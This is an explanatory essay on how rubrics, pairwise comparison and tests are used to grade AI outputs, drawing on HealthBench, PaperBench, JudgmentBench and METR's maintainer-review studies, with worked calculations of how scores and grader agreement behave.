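HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations, and 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who is a patient or health professional, and the tested model writes the reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,000 criteria in total, nearly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

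Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. A reply earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and it loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader only decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then

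score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth +8, +5 and −6, and the third describes a harmful statement. A reply that meets the first and third gets 8 − 6 = 2 points out of a possible 13, or 15%. Without the harmful statement, it would have scored 8/13, or 62%.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show part of a real case in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who has a bleeding joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The reply comes from DR. INFO, a medical assistant that the researchers' company sells.

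| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The total is −3 out of 25, or −12%. Leaving out the call for help counts twice, because the reply fails to earn 10 points and loses another 10. A reply that met both treatment criteria but left out the call would score 20%, while one that only told the clinician to call for help would score 40%. That ranking makes sense in an emergency, but it depends on the points the rubric's author chose.

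Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero, so a dangerous reply lowers a model's average no more than a useless one does. If a model scores −46% on one conversation and 100% on another, its average is 50% under this rule, but 27% if only a negative average is raised to zero.

### How far physicians and the automated grader agreed

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 does the grading. To test it, HealthBench's developers compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same criteria, using a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

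F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of criteria that both graders mark as met, b the number that only the first marks as met, and c the number that only the second does. The same formula gives an F1 score for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same test, explains that this makes the measure less sensitive than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common. Suppose a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and a lazy grader marks all 100. They agree on 80%, but the grader's F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

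Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, and the physicians' macro-F1 against each other was 0.681. The original test gave much the same result.

These figures are easier to interpret as kappas. If two graders mark criteria as met equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2. On that assumption, the physicians' agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, and the grader's agreement with them to about 0.41. The physicians only had to decide whether a reply met a written criterion, yet they agreed about as well as the 2021 NeurIPS committees did when deciding whether to accept a paper.

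GPT-4.1's slightly higher figure doesn't mean it is a better judge than a physician. If half the criteria are met and each physician sides with the majority view 80% of the time, two physicians will agree on 68% of verdicts, but a grader that always gives the majority view will agree with each of them on 80%. GPT-4.1's figure of about 71% is much closer to what another physician would score than to what a panel's consensus would score.

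The test also covers only 34 criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations, not the thousands that apply to a single conversation. It can't show whether a second physician would have written the same criteria or assigned them the same points.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a more careful design. Three senior physicians who hadn't worked on the rubrics graded 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements. They accepted the automated grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the grader easier to accept.

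### HealthBench scores since 2025

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it reported that its newest models' replies scored higher on the rubrics than physicians' replies. According to The Decoder, physicians could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those from physicians. Physicians who wrote replies without AI had the lowest scores.

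Part of the reason may be that a longer reply has more chances to earn points. A busy doctor might give a three-sentence answer that could be what the patient needs but still leave most of the criteria unmet. HealthBench deducts points for some faults, but its successor, HealthBench Professional, seems to deal with length more directly. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the newer benchmark's scores with an adjustment for length. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the benchmark uses real conversations between clinicians and AI models, and at least three physicians review every example.

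On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19% in 2025. GPT-5 scored 46%, and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 40% and 42%. Ravichandran and colleagues reported 68% for their own system, DR. INFO, in February 2026. They took the other models' scores from published results, so the comparison is fair only if all the evaluations treated negative scores the same way. Replies on this set often score below zero, so raising each negative score to zero before averaging could increase the result considerably.

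### PaperBench's tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) arranges its criteria as a tree, because rebuilding a paper's results takes an expert at least several days and a flat list of ten criteria would hardly describe the work. It uses 20 papers that earned a talk or a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it may not use their code and doesn't see the rubric. It must submit its own code, with a script that runs everything. The evaluators run the script on a clean machine to distinguish results that the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

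PaperBench arranges each rubric as a tree. The requirement at the top is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. PaperBench splits this into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements, called leaves, each get a pass or a fail. Every requirement also has a weight for its importance relative to the others on the same branch. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the calculation continues up to the top.

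Here is a small invented tree, with weights in brackets:

| Branch | Leaves | Branch score |
|---|---|---|
| Method implemented (2) | Model built correctly (3): pass. Training code correct (1): fail | 3/4 = 75% |
| Experiments run (1) | First experiment (1): pass. Second experiment (1): fail | 1/2 = 50% |
| Results match (1) | Main finding reproduced (1): fail | 0% |

The overall score is (2 × 75% + 1 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 50%. If the results had a weight of 2 and the method a weight of 1, the same verdicts would produce 31%.

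PaperBench's rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest rubric has 69 and the largest has 1,963, but every paper counts equally in the final average. A verdict on one leaf of the smallest rubric therefore affects the final average, on average, about 28 times as much as a verdict on one leaf of the largest.

Each leaf tests whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. Only 566 leaves, about 7%, test for matching results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching results would be enough to define a replication, but they added the other two types of leaf so that agents could get credit for partial progress.

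### PaperBench's grader and the human researchers

Grading one attempt by hand took the researchers tens of hours in early trials, so they built an automated grader on OpenAI's o3-mini. It judges each leaf of the rubric separately, after reading the paper and the files that seem most relevant. They tested it on partial replications of five papers that people had already graded. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It cost $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's work.

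The grader did best at checking results, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst at judging code, with 0.72. This is a problem because the agents earned nearly all their points for code:

| | Overall | Code correct | Code ran | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts (3 papers) | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1, told to work step by step (20 papers) | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
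| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard set-up (20 papers) | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

o1 scored 24% by writing a fair amount of code that looked right to the grader, but it reproduced practically none of the findings, so the score doesn't mean that it replicated a quarter of the research. The test also treated the human graders' verdicts as correct, so it doesn't show how often two experts would disagree about the same code.

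PaperBench also compared o1 with eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. They tried to replicate four papers, with three attempts at each, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, these attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

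The comparison favours the humans in three ways. Their score comes from the best of three attempts, whereas o1's appears to be an average over its runs. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and they could use AI assistants. They still met few of the criteria for results, so the rubric is hard for people too.

Scores depended on the set-up as much as on the model. When the researchers stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. All of these scores are now out of date, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may also have been trained on the original authors' code, because most of it is online. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) describes the company's successor, PaperBench+, which has harder, original tasks written by experts. Original tasks should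 reduce that problem, at least until they become public.

### What rubrics buy and what they cost

A rubric gives a reason for every mark. A doctor who thinks the reply about the haemophilia patient deserved more than −12% can see which criteria it failed and argue about the dose or the call for help.

Partial credit can show differences between agents even when none of them completes the task. No agent in the original PaperBench experiments came close to replicating a whole paper, so a pass-or-fail benchmark would have given them all zero. Under the rubric, o3-mini scored 2.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%.

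Other people can also reuse the criteria. Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical expertise, entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI-written summaries above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. There were 41,180 criteria to check, so a new panel of physicians would have taken far longer.

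The same study also shows what a rubric can miss. Agnoli and colleagues separately checked the summaries' citations and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. Citation support was unrelated to how accurate the summaries were by the physicians' criteria. The HealthBench score alone would not have shown the bad citations, which matter a lot in a search engine.

Writing the criteria takes a lot of expert time. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, from first reading the paper to final approval. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. It also struggled to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, and AI models of the time couldn't produce reliable ones on their own.

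The time experts spend writing a rubric is easier to justify when one rubric serves many deliverables. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, spent more than ten hours of expert time on a rubric for summaries of legal cases, but used it for 100 cases. They compare each rubric item in a model's summary with the same item in a human professional's summary, so mentioning a topic isn't enough. This mattered because the models covered more than 67% of the required aspects, but often inaccurately, and the best model's overall F1 score was only 26.8%.

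The weights are a weaker part of the method. In PaperBench they come from careful discussion, but Starace and colleagues admit that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. An evaluator could at least report how much the scores change under other reasonable weights. If two systems swap ranks when the weights change, their ranking depends on who wrote the rubric as much as on the work.

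### Rubrics for bankers, lawyers and teachers

Despite these costs, the method has spread to other professions. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting judge whether responses met specific criteria, and collected more than 7,000 of these judgments. The best model, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 65.9%. *ProfBench* also introduced automated graders that cut the cost of evaluation by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

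*Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) covers 1,346 tasks in fields including law, education and healthcare. An AI model drafts each rubric from an expert's reference answer, and experts then rewrite the draft. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria, with weights from 1 to 10. The drafts save time, but they may steer the experts towards criteria that are easy for an AI model to state.

The best model averaged about 66%, but scores varied widely between fields. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in science and engineering. The team removed tasks that lacked clear criteria for success or depended on subjective preference. The scores therefore cover the parts of each profession that suit a rubric, and are weak evidence of how well a model would judge when to settle a lawsuit or when to let a class depart from the lesson plan.

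### Sadler's objection and the reply

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that badly written rubrics are not the only cause of the problem. The paper is about university coursework, such as essays and designs, where very different pieces can be equally good. Experienced markers sometimes judge a piece brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

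One explanation is that any list includes only some of the possible criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. If a quality turns out to be decisive but isn't on the list, a marker who follows the rules has to ignore it. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words.

Sadler also objects to adding up the marks. Addition lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, even when an expert would say it shouldn't, as with the password manager that displayed saved passwords in plain text. Addition also doesn't account for two faults that are harmless separately but may ruin the work together, and six criteria form 15 pairs.

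A different scoring rule can answer part of this objection. Sadler describes one in which work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade. *Xpertbench* labels each criterion essential, important or optional, so an evaluator could fail any deliverable that misses an essential one. That would address the problem with the passwords, but it would not account for a quality that nobody listed.

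In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reviewed 27 publications and found that, with a few exceptions, the support for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Many critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Campbell and Bokhove summarise the review in *Revitalising rubrics* and apply this point to Sadler in particular, whose observations come from conversations with other academics.

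The reply has a fair point about how often the problem occurs, since Sadler doesn't measure this. It is less convincing about the scoring rule, because a sum can't represent a veto, and showing this requires no data. Campbell and Bokhove defend rubrics mainly as a way to help students learn, and say that most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics this way. That defense doesn't apply to a benchmark, where the rubric exists only to produce a score.

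Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while they graded two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many didn't use the written criteria. Those who did mostly used them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a mark. This supports Sadler's account of how people grade, but doesn't show that the lecturers' overall judgements were any better. Sadler acknowledges that overall judgements have faults too, such as marks that drift over a long session or depend on the quality of the previous piece.

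Graders can be more consistent when the criteria are narrow. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) graded medical consultations with criteria specific to each case and with broad ratings of qualities such as empathy and clarity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between graders was 0.915 for the total score on the specific criteria, and the broad ratings were more variable. Some of that advantage comes from adding up many items, which lets errors cancel out. The result also concerns reliability, so it doesn't address Sadler's objection about validity.

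Automated grading makes the objection more serious in one respect. The lecturers could quietly adjust their marks when the criteria produced a result they didn't believe. PaperBench's grader scores each leaf separately and never assesses the whole submission, so nothing corrects a misleading total.

Sadler proposes testing any rubric in two ways, by looking for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion and for work that does well on all of them but isn't good. The trial rubrics for the Remote Labor Index failed the second test. PaperBench would probably do better, because the original paper determines most of what a good replication must contain, whereas a design brief or a legal argument leaves much more open. *JudgmentBench* compares two ways of grading legal work by having lawyers score it with rubrics and judge pieces of work against each other.

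## JudgmentBench: lawyers score by rubric and by comparison

School examiners were debating marking and comparison long before anyone graded AI outputs. Supporters of comparison relied on Thurstone's finding that people compare better than they rate. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes how examiners adopted comparison when checking exam standards. They had previously judged each script against their own internal standard, but now they put two scripts side by side and decided which was better.

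Pollitt wanted to go further and replace marks altogether, as the title of his 2004 conference paper, "Let's stop marking exams", suggests. Examiners would compare each essay with many others, and a statistical model would turn their choices into scores. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and began mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. Before that, examiners presumably judged the work as a whole.

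Comparison also avoids one problem caused by the halo effect, in which an examiner's overall impression of an essay influences every mark. Ten marks may then carry little more information than one. The effect is hard to measure because good writers often do well on several criteria at once, so their marks should rise together anyway. An examiner who compares two essays also relies on an overall impression, but records it as a single judgment, so it isn't mistaken for ten separate findings.

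Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, doubted that comparing essays side by side improves judgement. They used 150 exam essays that 17 markers had marked and 16 other examiners had compared in pairs. They turned the marks into artificial comparisons by counting the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as scores from the real comparisons. This suggests that comparison works because a model combines many judgements of each essay, about 13 in this case, and that marks would work just as well if they were combined in the same way.

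### Fixing the order of quality beforehand

Benton and Gallacher could check their scores against the pupils' other exams. Legal work rarely allows such a check, since a strong brief can lose. Researchers also can't define quality by rubric scores or lawyers' preferences and then test which method measures it better, because the method used to define quality would win. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity by producing texts whose order of quality they had decided in advance.

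JudgmentBench uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks that former lawyers at large firms wrote for the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen of the 30 concern business transactions and 14 litigation. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause to favour the client more, and another is to draft questions for prospective jurors.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers set all six to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") and changed nothing else. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad text.

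A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4 also compared pairs of texts, preferring excellent to good 69% of the time and good to intermediate 67% of the time. Other ways of creating the levels produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers chose a harder test so that comparison wouldn't be trivial. The GPT-5.4 check wasn't quite neutral between the methods, because it showed that a grader could tell the levels apart by comparing texts, and Yang and colleagues describe no similar check with the rubrics.

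The 51 lawyers who judged the texts had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the methods, never using both on the same task.

For each task, the lawyer saw one text from each level. When using the rubric, the lawyer scored all three texts on the task's 2 to 26 criteria, some of which deducted points for faults such as invented facts. When comparing, the lawyer judged all three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, from about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

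### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where pooled results put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison did better on every measure. The rubrics' 17 out of 30 could easily have occurred by chance. The gap between the correlations looks enormous, but the gap between individual judgements is only about 13 percentage points. Both gaps come from the same data, so they differ in size because of how the researchers summarised it.

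To calculate the correlations, they pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, ranked the three levels and compared that ranking with the intended one. If there are no ties, the rank correlation for n items is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. With three items this becomes 1 − Σd²/4, which can take only four values:

| Pooled ranking | Correlation |
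|---|---|
| Exactly as intended | 1 |
| Two neighbouring levels swapped | 0.5 |
| One level moved from one end to the other | −0.5 |
| Completely reversed | −1 |

So a swap lowers a task's correlation by half a point even if the pooled scores of the two levels were almost equal.

Pooling also removes much of the noise in individual judgements. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, as with comparison, a majority of 17 lawyers will favour it about 93% of the time. If each favours it only 54.2% of the time, as with rubrics, the majority will favour it about 64% of the time. The actual pooled results were similar, putting a pair of levels in the right order 91% of the time with comparison and 57% with rubrics. Pooling therefore widens the gap between the methods from 13 points to 34. The gap roughly doubles again when expressed as a correlation, because correlations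 run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

The pooled figure is more relevant to a benchmark that ranks AI systems using many graders, while the 66.9% is more relevant to someone who asks one colleague which of two memos is better. Yang and colleagues point out that adding more graders wouldn't necessarily improve the rubric rankings. If the criteria don't reward the differences between the levels, the average scores settle on the wrong order.

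In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 0.669 corresponds to a gap of

ln(0.669 / 0.331) ≈ 0.70

between two quality scores, or odds of about 2 to 1. For the rubrics, the gap is about 0.17. The 0.70 is an average over neighbouring levels and the two extremes. If the levels are evenly spaced, a gap of about 0.54 between neighbours gives the same overall win rate. A text would then beat one from the level below about 63% of the time, and an excellent text would beat an intermediate one nearly 75% of the time. These are modest differences, and a single lawyer often missed them.

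Three comparisons took about 6 minutes and three rubric scores about 14, but this saving may disappear when there are many texts to rank. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) timed examiners on school essays. Comparing two essays took 3.65 minutes, and marking one in full took 8.92. But each essay needed about ten comparisons before the scores were reliable and predicted the pupils' marks on a similar essay well. For 1,000 essays, that would take 304 hours, about twice as long as ordinary marking by one person. Three markers who only placed each essay in broad levels would need 157 hours, and their combined scores predicted marks on the similar essay equally well.

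### When the weaker text was longer

The excellent texts were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-quality text was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A grader who always picked the longer text would therefore have far outscored the lawyers, who got 66.9%. The lawyers clearly didn't judge by length alone, but it could still have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent text in each pair stayed the same. The model wrote a new version of the other text at the same quality setting, but made it longer than the excellent text by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent text had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

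The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage from everything else. Length at first favoured the excellent text and then counted against it:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original advantage above chance (0.133 of 0.203). If the texts were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%. It also assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it.

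The lawyers may have been biased towards longer texts. They worked fast. In half of the comparisons, one text was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. At 300 words a minute, which Benton and Gallacher describe as close to a good reader's speed on screen, reading 600 words takes two minutes, slightly more than the median time for the whole comparison. The lawyers may have remembered some of the text, since each text appeared in two of the three pairs, but many of them probably skimmed, and length is easy to notice when skimming.

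But length can also make legal work better. A memo needs more words to cover an exception or a competing interpretation, and the prompt asked for completeness and nuance. The longer versions of the weaker texts may have been better, because a model that has to write three times as much will probably add some useful analysis along with the padding. If so, the lawyers had good reason to change their minds.

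The experiment can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to pad a text with paragraphs that only repeat earlier points, or shorten an excellent text without removing any arguments, and see whether the lawyers' preferences change.

The length check also makes the main result less certain. Comparison beat the rubrics by 12.7 percentage points, while the part associated with length is 13.3 points. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, but if that part were all bias and length didn't bias rubric scores, comparison might have no advantage left. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the longer texts, so the effect of length on those scores is unknown. A longer text has more chances both to meet a criterion and to lose points. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, excellent texts earned an average of 0.9 more points than intermediate ones but lost 1.1 more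 in penalties.

Comparison doesn't always favour length more than marking does. In Benton and Gallacher's study, essay length was related to scores in much the same way under both methods. Very short essays scored badly, and very long ones scored no better than average. Those examiners spent 3.5 minutes on two essays of about 500 words each, which was enough time to read both.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

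Part of the problem is that the lawyers' scores on individual criteria often didn't separate excellent texts from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on the same criterion, both got the same number of points about 75% of the time. The excellent text got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Total scores varied widely, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

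The criteria may have measured too few of the qualities that the researchers had varied. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of them matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A text could therefore be more nuanced or take a position more readily without gaining many points. Better criteria might narrow the gap. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised automated graders' agreement with the lawyers' rubric verdicts by filtering out criteria that the graders applied inconsistently.

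The halo effect doesn't seem to have been strong. If the lawyers' overall impressions had influenced their marks on every criterion, the rubric totals should have followed their preferences more closely. This assumes they formed similar impressions when scoring and when comparing.

The results also differ from Benton and Gallacher's. Yang and colleagues calculated the rubrics' 54.2% by counting the text with the higher score as the winner, which is how Benton and Gallacher made their artificial comparisons. This method worked as well as real comparison for the school essays, but much worse for the legal texts.

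One likely reason is that English exam markers usually place an essay in a broad level of performance before choosing the exact mark, while the legal rubrics add up points for many small items. *JudgmentBench* may therefore be stronger evidence against checklists than in favour of comparison. Asking some of the lawyers for one overall mark out of ten would have tested this, because they would have judged the whole text without comparing it with another.

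### Disagreement and seniority

In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who judged the same task and pair of levels. Two of these lawyers agreed with each other only 55.3% of the time. That is about the rate expected if each lawyer independently chose the higher level two-thirds of the time, whatever the task. So the lawyers shared a mild preference for the higher level but showed little sign of agreement beyond that.

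However, they usually saw different versions of the texts. Exactly the same pair went to more than one lawyer in only three cases, so the study can't show how often two lawyers would agree about the same two memos. The rubric scoring had 206 such overlaps, with moderate agreement of 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The advantage of comparison also varied with experience:

| Years of experience | Comparison | Rubric | Difference in points |
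|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison may be mentally easier than rubric scoring, or may let experts use knowledge they can't put into criteria. If such knowledge were the main reason, we would expect the most experienced lawyers to benefit most from comparison, but they benefited least. They also chose the intended order least often.

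I doubt that long experience makes lawyers worse judges. The intended order may not fully match what senior lawyers value, and some may prefer a shorter memo to a more thorough one. The pattern could also be chance, since only seven lawyers had at least 20 years' experience.

Another limit is that all six qualities rose and fell together, which probably made an overall judgement easier. A real brief may be deep but imprecise. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge texts that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. It favoured the text with the higher average quality 58% of the time when comparing and 45% when using rubrics. The gap was about the same as before, but no lawyers judged these mixed texts. Instructions to be "excellent" may also change a model's style in ways that a reader notices without following the legal argument.

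Seven other automated graders also did better with comparison on the original texts. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89.0% of the time by comparison and 46.5% with the rubrics. Always choosing the longer text would have scored even higher, so this result doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than the lawyers.

### What rubrics are still for

*SoK*, the review that recommends rubrics as the default for legal grading, objects that the rubrics in this study had not been validated against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they cover, and a rubric can detect this. On four US law-school exams with 205 student scripts, GPT-5's comparisons of scripts using a rubric followed the professors' grades no better than its direct rubric scores. This evidence is useful because the students' work varied naturally, but it concerns an automated grader.

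*SoK* also argues that a preference alone can't justify an exam grade. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, so a list of comparisons won and lost wouldn't be enough.

Yang and colleagues largely accept this. They still consider rubrics useful for diagnosis and don't recommend abandoning them. If lawyers prefer one system's memos to another's, the developer of the weaker system still needs to know whether to fix omitted deadlines or muddled reasoning. The researchers suggest giving graders a rubric to consult while they compare, or working out criteria from comparisons experts have already made. They tested neither idea, but other researchers can use the published data to try new rubrics on the same texts. *RubriX* (2026) already uses the lawyers' scores on individual criteria to test automated graders.

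*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026), a newer legal benchmark, is designed to compare responses, ranking them by the preferences of several lawyers. Its tasks come from areas including litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid. Guha accepts that experts may reasonably disagree and proposes separate leaderboards for individual lawyers, which would suit a firm that wants a system to match one partner's taste. Reporting each response's length with the rankings would let others check how much of that taste is a preference for longer answers.

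## Code that passes its tests: would the maintainer merge it?

With software, unlike with the legal memos, researchers can run a project's tests on a code change and also show the change to the maintainers, who decide what to merge. Comparing the test results with the maintainers' judgments shows what the tests miss.

Tests can pass a bad change, which is a false pass, or reject a good one, which is a false failure. Whether a pass is false depends on what the score is supposed to mean. When a change fixes a bug but duplicates code the project already has, the pass is correct if the score means that the bug is gone, but false if people read the score as the share of work a project could use.

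### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. People had already resolved these issues, taking an average of 1.3 hours each, and written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent passed all the tests for an issue 38% of the time.

METR staff then reviewed one change for each of 15 issues, knowing that an AI had written it. Four of the changes had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

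| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the changes that passed had much the same problems as those that failed. One function, which cuts text without splitting emoji, worked correctly but didn't use the project's existing function for counting characters. It also lacked proper tests and documentation.

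The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time people had taken to do the whole job. Test results were a poor guide to how much work an individual change still needed. One change that failed two tests needed an estimated 20 minutes, while another whose core code worked needed 30.

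Four passing changes is a very small sample. Even if half of all such changes were mergeable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four were. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they didn't review any human-written changes, so we can't tell how strict they were.

### Four maintainers and a human baseline

METR (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses in a larger study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, though some may have guessed from the style.

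The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This is less surprising given the NeurIPS experiments, in which each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already accepted, so they probably rejected some good AI code too. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of the human-written code that the maintainers accepted. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, a little over half of the test-passing changes count as acceptable, and the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers'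 acceptance rate falls from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't account for this. At 55%, about 70% of the test-passing AI changes would be acceptable, and at 81%, a little under half would be. The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers were wrong to reject the human changes. If the projects' standards have risen since the original merges, the unadjusted gap is a better guide to what maintainers would merge today.

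The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem. Code quality explains why better test results didn't always mean more usable work. 60 of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests, compared with 51 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus's changes than Sonnet's. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

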